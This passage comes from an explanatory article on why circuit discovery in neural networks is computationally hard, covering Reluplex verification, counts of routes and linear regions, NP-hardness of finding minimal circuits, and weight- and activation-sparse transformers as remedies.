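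A verifier could treat each ReLU as either on or off and solve the resulting linear problem for every combination. With 300 neurons, there are about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations. Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, avoids most of them by splitting a neuron into two cases only when it can't make progress otherwise. They used it on 45 experimental aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 ReLUs. For example, they proved that one network always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away, within specified ranges of speed and direction.

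The networks Reluplex was tested on take only a few numbers as input. GPT-2 small computes 36,864 MLP neuron activations for each token. Its attention heads also multiply activations together, which Reluplex can't represent exactly because it handles only linear equations and ReLUs.

### Counting routes

Another way to see the difficulty is to count the routes through a model. In each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a route can skip the attention heads or pass through one of 12, which gives 13 options. It can then skip the MLP or pass through it, which gives 2. The total is

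$$(13 \times 2)^{12} = 26^{12} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{16}$$

This count includes only components. An attention head can also carry information from a token to any later token, so about $10^{22}$ routes lead from the first token of a ten-token prompt to the last.

Large numbers of routes can sometimes be analysed together. In an attribution graph, the strength of a path is the product of its edge weights, so a single matrix inversion can add up all the paths. But when routes meet at a nonlinear step, their effects no longer add up, as the earlier path-patching example showed. An analyst may then have to test combinations of routes, which far outnumber the routes themselves.

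### How many linear pieces a network has

The activation patterns of a ReLU network divide its inputs into regions, as in the earlier two-neuron example. A list of the regions, with the linear function for each, would describe the network completely. The maximum number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers, but trained networks seem to have far fewer.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, studied the average number of regions in networks with random weights. For $N$ neurons and $d$ inputs, where $N$ is much larger than $d$, they predicted about

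$$\frac{N^d}{d!}$$

regions, regardless of the number of layers. A network with two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons should have $96^2/2 = 4{,}608$. By contrast, a formula given in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) shows that some choice of weights produces at least 135,424.

Hanin and Rolnick then trained networks of this size to memorise random labels for random points, a task on which extra regions should help. The number of regions rose, but never by more than a small constant factor. They proved a bound only under certain conditions on the weights, which training may not preserve, so the evidence for trained networks is experimental.

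This is encouraging for small networks, but the number of inputs appears as an exponent. A ReLU MLP layer with GPT-2 small's dimensions (3,072 neurons and 768 inputs) and typical random weights would have more than $10^{748}$ regions. A model that processed a trillion tokens would visit at most a trillion of them, so nearly all would never matter in practice, but an analyst couldn't tell from the weights alone which regions would matter.

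The computation needed to count regions exactly also grows quickly. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) gave the first method for exact counting, which turns the network into an optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) extends its exact counts from two inputs to three and reports that the extra dimension substantially increases the computation needed for the search.

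### What a branch tells an analyst

Branches multiply the paths through a program, but they also give an analyst two advantages.

An analyst tracing a run of a program can often ignore code that didn't execute. Suppose a text editor has 200 commands with 500 instructions each, and a run uses only the "save" command. To find out how that run produced its file, the analyst can usually ignore the other 99,500 instructions. Implicit flows are an exception.

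The other advantage is that conditions, such as the test at line 5 of program P, divide inputs into cases with short descriptions. Activation patterns also divide inputs into cases, but describing each case takes thousands of conditions per token. Mixture-of-experts routing lets an analyst ignore the unselected experts, although each selected expert is still dense.

In GPT-2 small, a dense transformer, a backward search from the output reaches all 157 other nodes in the component graph, so an analyst who wants a smaller graph has to set a threshold for which effects to keep.

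### Small edges that add up

The trouble with such a threshold is that it judges each edge separately. Suppose 20 edges each add 0.2 to a logit difference, for a total of 4, while 30,000 others each add or subtract 0.001. A threshold of 0.01 keeps the 20 large edges and discards the rest, so the circuit gives 4. The full model's result depends on the signs of the discarded edges:

| Small edges | Their total | Full model |
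|---|---|---|
| 50% positive | 0 | 4 |
| 55% positive | 3 | 7 |
| 45% positive | −3 | 1 |
| none positive | −30 | −26 |

Training adjusts all the weights together, so there is no reason to assume the signs of the small edges are independent. If they were independent coin flips, the edges would typically add up to about 0.17 in either direction, and discarding them would do little harm. But even a slight imbalance in the signs could cancel most of the circuit's effect. Measuring the faithfulness of the whole circuit would reveal the gap on the tested prompts but not which edges to restore, since none matters much alone.

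Nonlinear steps can hide a combined effect from tests of single edges. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input is −1, and patching any one of 100 edges raises this input by 0.02. A single patch leaves the input at −0.98, so the output stays at exactly 0. Patching all 100 raises the input to 1, and the output becomes 1. An analyst who tested each edge separately would miss all 100 at any threshold above zero.

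ACDC keeps earlier patches in place, so in a similar search the output would start to change at the 51st patch. But each patch from then on would change it by only 0.02, so with a threshold of 0.03 the search would still discard all 100 edges.

### Finding the smallest circuit

Testing edges or components together to find the smallest set that reproduces the behaviour is impractical because there are too many possible sets. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for indirect object identification has 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, and there are about $3 \times 10^{28}$ ways to choose 26 heads. Testing all of them at a billion per second would take almost a trillion years.

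A cleverer search might avoid most of these tests, but probably not for every network. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied many versions of the problem for multi-layer perceptrons. One version is to find the smallest part of a network that gives the same output as the whole on a single input, which is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems above. Many of the versions remain hard even if the answer only has to be approximately right.

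Requiring a circuit to work on all inputs makes the problem harder still. An analyst can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it, but even checking that it works on all inputs is a verification problem like the one Katz and colleagues studied.

Adolfi and colleagues also found more modest goals that a fast algorithm can reach. One is a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron that it can't lose. A binary search can find one:

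1. Put the neurons in any order. With none removed, the output is right. Suppose that with all of them removed, it is wrong.
2. Remove the first half of the list and run the network. If the output is still right, the breaking point is later in the list. If it is wrong, the breaking point is earlier.
3. Keep halving the remaining range until removing one more neuron changes the output from right to wrong.

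For 36,864 neurons, this takes about 16 runs. The result is guaranteed to contain one essential neuron, but all the others might be unnecessary.

### Do worst cases matter?

The main objection to these results is that they describe worst cases. Hardness proofs use networks built to encode difficult logical formulas, and ordinary training may never produce similar networks. Reluplex proved useful properties of real networks although its task is NP-complete, and Hanin and Rolnick found far fewer regions than the maximum. ACDC found faithful circuits in GPT-2 small with a few thousand runs.

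Adolfi and colleagues partly address this objection by asking whether the problems become easy when some feature of the network or circuit is small, as it might be in real models even if it isn't in arbitrary networks. Many versions of the problem stayed hard under the restrictions they considered.

This weakens the objection but doesn't refute it, because trained networks may have some other structure that makes the search easier. Assuming that NP-complete problems have no fast algorithms, the hardness results rule out an efficient method that always finds the smallest circuit. They don't show that a search will fail on a particular trained model. Finding a faithful circuit doesn't show that it is the smallest, though. On the Greater-Than task, for example, MechRL's faithful circuit was more than five times the size of ACDC's, and one smaller than ACDC's might exist.

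### Training with most weights set to zero

If dense connections cause much of the difficulty, one remedy is to train networks without them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code with most weights forced to zero. They started with a dense network and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

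A connection with zero weight has no effect on any input, so an analyst can remove it without choosing a threshold. A single MLP neuron in GPT-2 small has 768 input weights and 768 output weights. In one of the sparse models, two MLP neurons and two attention channels (single entries in a head's vectors) have only 41 connections in total to the rest of the network.

To measure the benefit, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks that require the model to choose between two possible next tokens. They then searched for the smallest circuit that does each task well enough when every activation outside the circuit is set to its average value. The threshold was usually a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right token a probability of roughly 86%. At any given loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense model equally good at predicting code. Removing only the circuit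 severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

One circuit closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point at which a component reads from or writes to one entry of the residual stream. It works in two steps:

1. The first MLP layer computes two numbers at the opening mark. One is positive for any quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
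2. A later attention head uses the first number as a key to find the opening mark. It uses the second as a value, which tells it which kind to copy to the end of the string.

These 9 edges are among the 41 connections of the two neurons and two attention channels, so an analyst could do most of the tracing from the weights. Other circuits are harder to isolate. The circuit that determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two has six main channels, with 283 connections to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues left other components, with another 1,217 connections, out of their simplified account, and they think this circuit would be difficult to trace without examples of the task.

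Exact slices can also grow quickly in a sparse network. If every node had ten incoming edges, a backward search could reach 100 nodes after two steps and 100,000 after five. Sparse weights leave fewer edges to follow at each step, but a long search may still reach most of the network.

### Predicting a failure from a circuit

The bracket circuit let Gao and colleagues predict mistakes by the model. An attention head detects opening brackets and averages the detector's value over all the tokens so far. A later head uses a high average as evidence that the list is nested. If each opening bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0, two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one.

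Gao and colleagues confirmed this in the full, unpruned model. They could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by putting extra opening brackets in a comment before the list. Long lists caused the same failure in dense models of similar ability, which suggests the dense models use a similar method.

### What sparse weights cost

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Gao and colleagues improved both by widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed, but they had trouble preserving interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes the extra computing power needed and this limit on size as unsolved.

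Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce frontier models, so they also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other type of quotation mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These tests suggest that parts of the two models correspond, but they don't show that the sparse circuit fully explains the dense one.

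*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually. This was not true of the dense models used for comparison, which included Pythia-70m. In a dense model, the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

### Letting only a few neurons fire

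*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) keeps the weights dense but limits the activations. Each MLP layer in the main model has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight with the largest activations can have a nonzero output at each token. The model has five layers, so at most 40 of its 40,960 neurons are active per token. This restores one advantage of branches, because an analyst explaining a particular run can ignore the neurons that output zero.

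For 14 of 15 prompts, Korznikov and colleagues found a circuit of at most 50 neurons that gave the predicted token at least 95% of the probability the full model gave it. The median circuit had 12 neurons. On "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to predict "eat". Some of these neurons responded to words in the prompt, others to hunger or to named characters, and neurons in later layers promoted verbs such as "eat". When the researchers removed these 11 neurons, the model still gave "eat" 20% of its original probability, so parts of the model outside the circuit also supported the answer.

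The individual neurons were also easier to describe. A language model wrote a description of each neuron and used it to predict which pieces of text would activate the neuron. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same prediction error. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

This method needed far fewer extra resources than sparse weights did. To match the dense model's prediction error, the sparse model needed MLP layers eight times as wide. Across the 35 models that Korznikov and colleagues trained, reducing the number of active neurons per layer from 64 to 8 required layers about 2.3 times as wide for the same error. But all 35 had five layers and were trained only on short children's stories, so it is unclear whether a general-purpose language model would need so few extra resources. The method also leaves attention dense,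 so an analyst can't set aside any heads in the same way.
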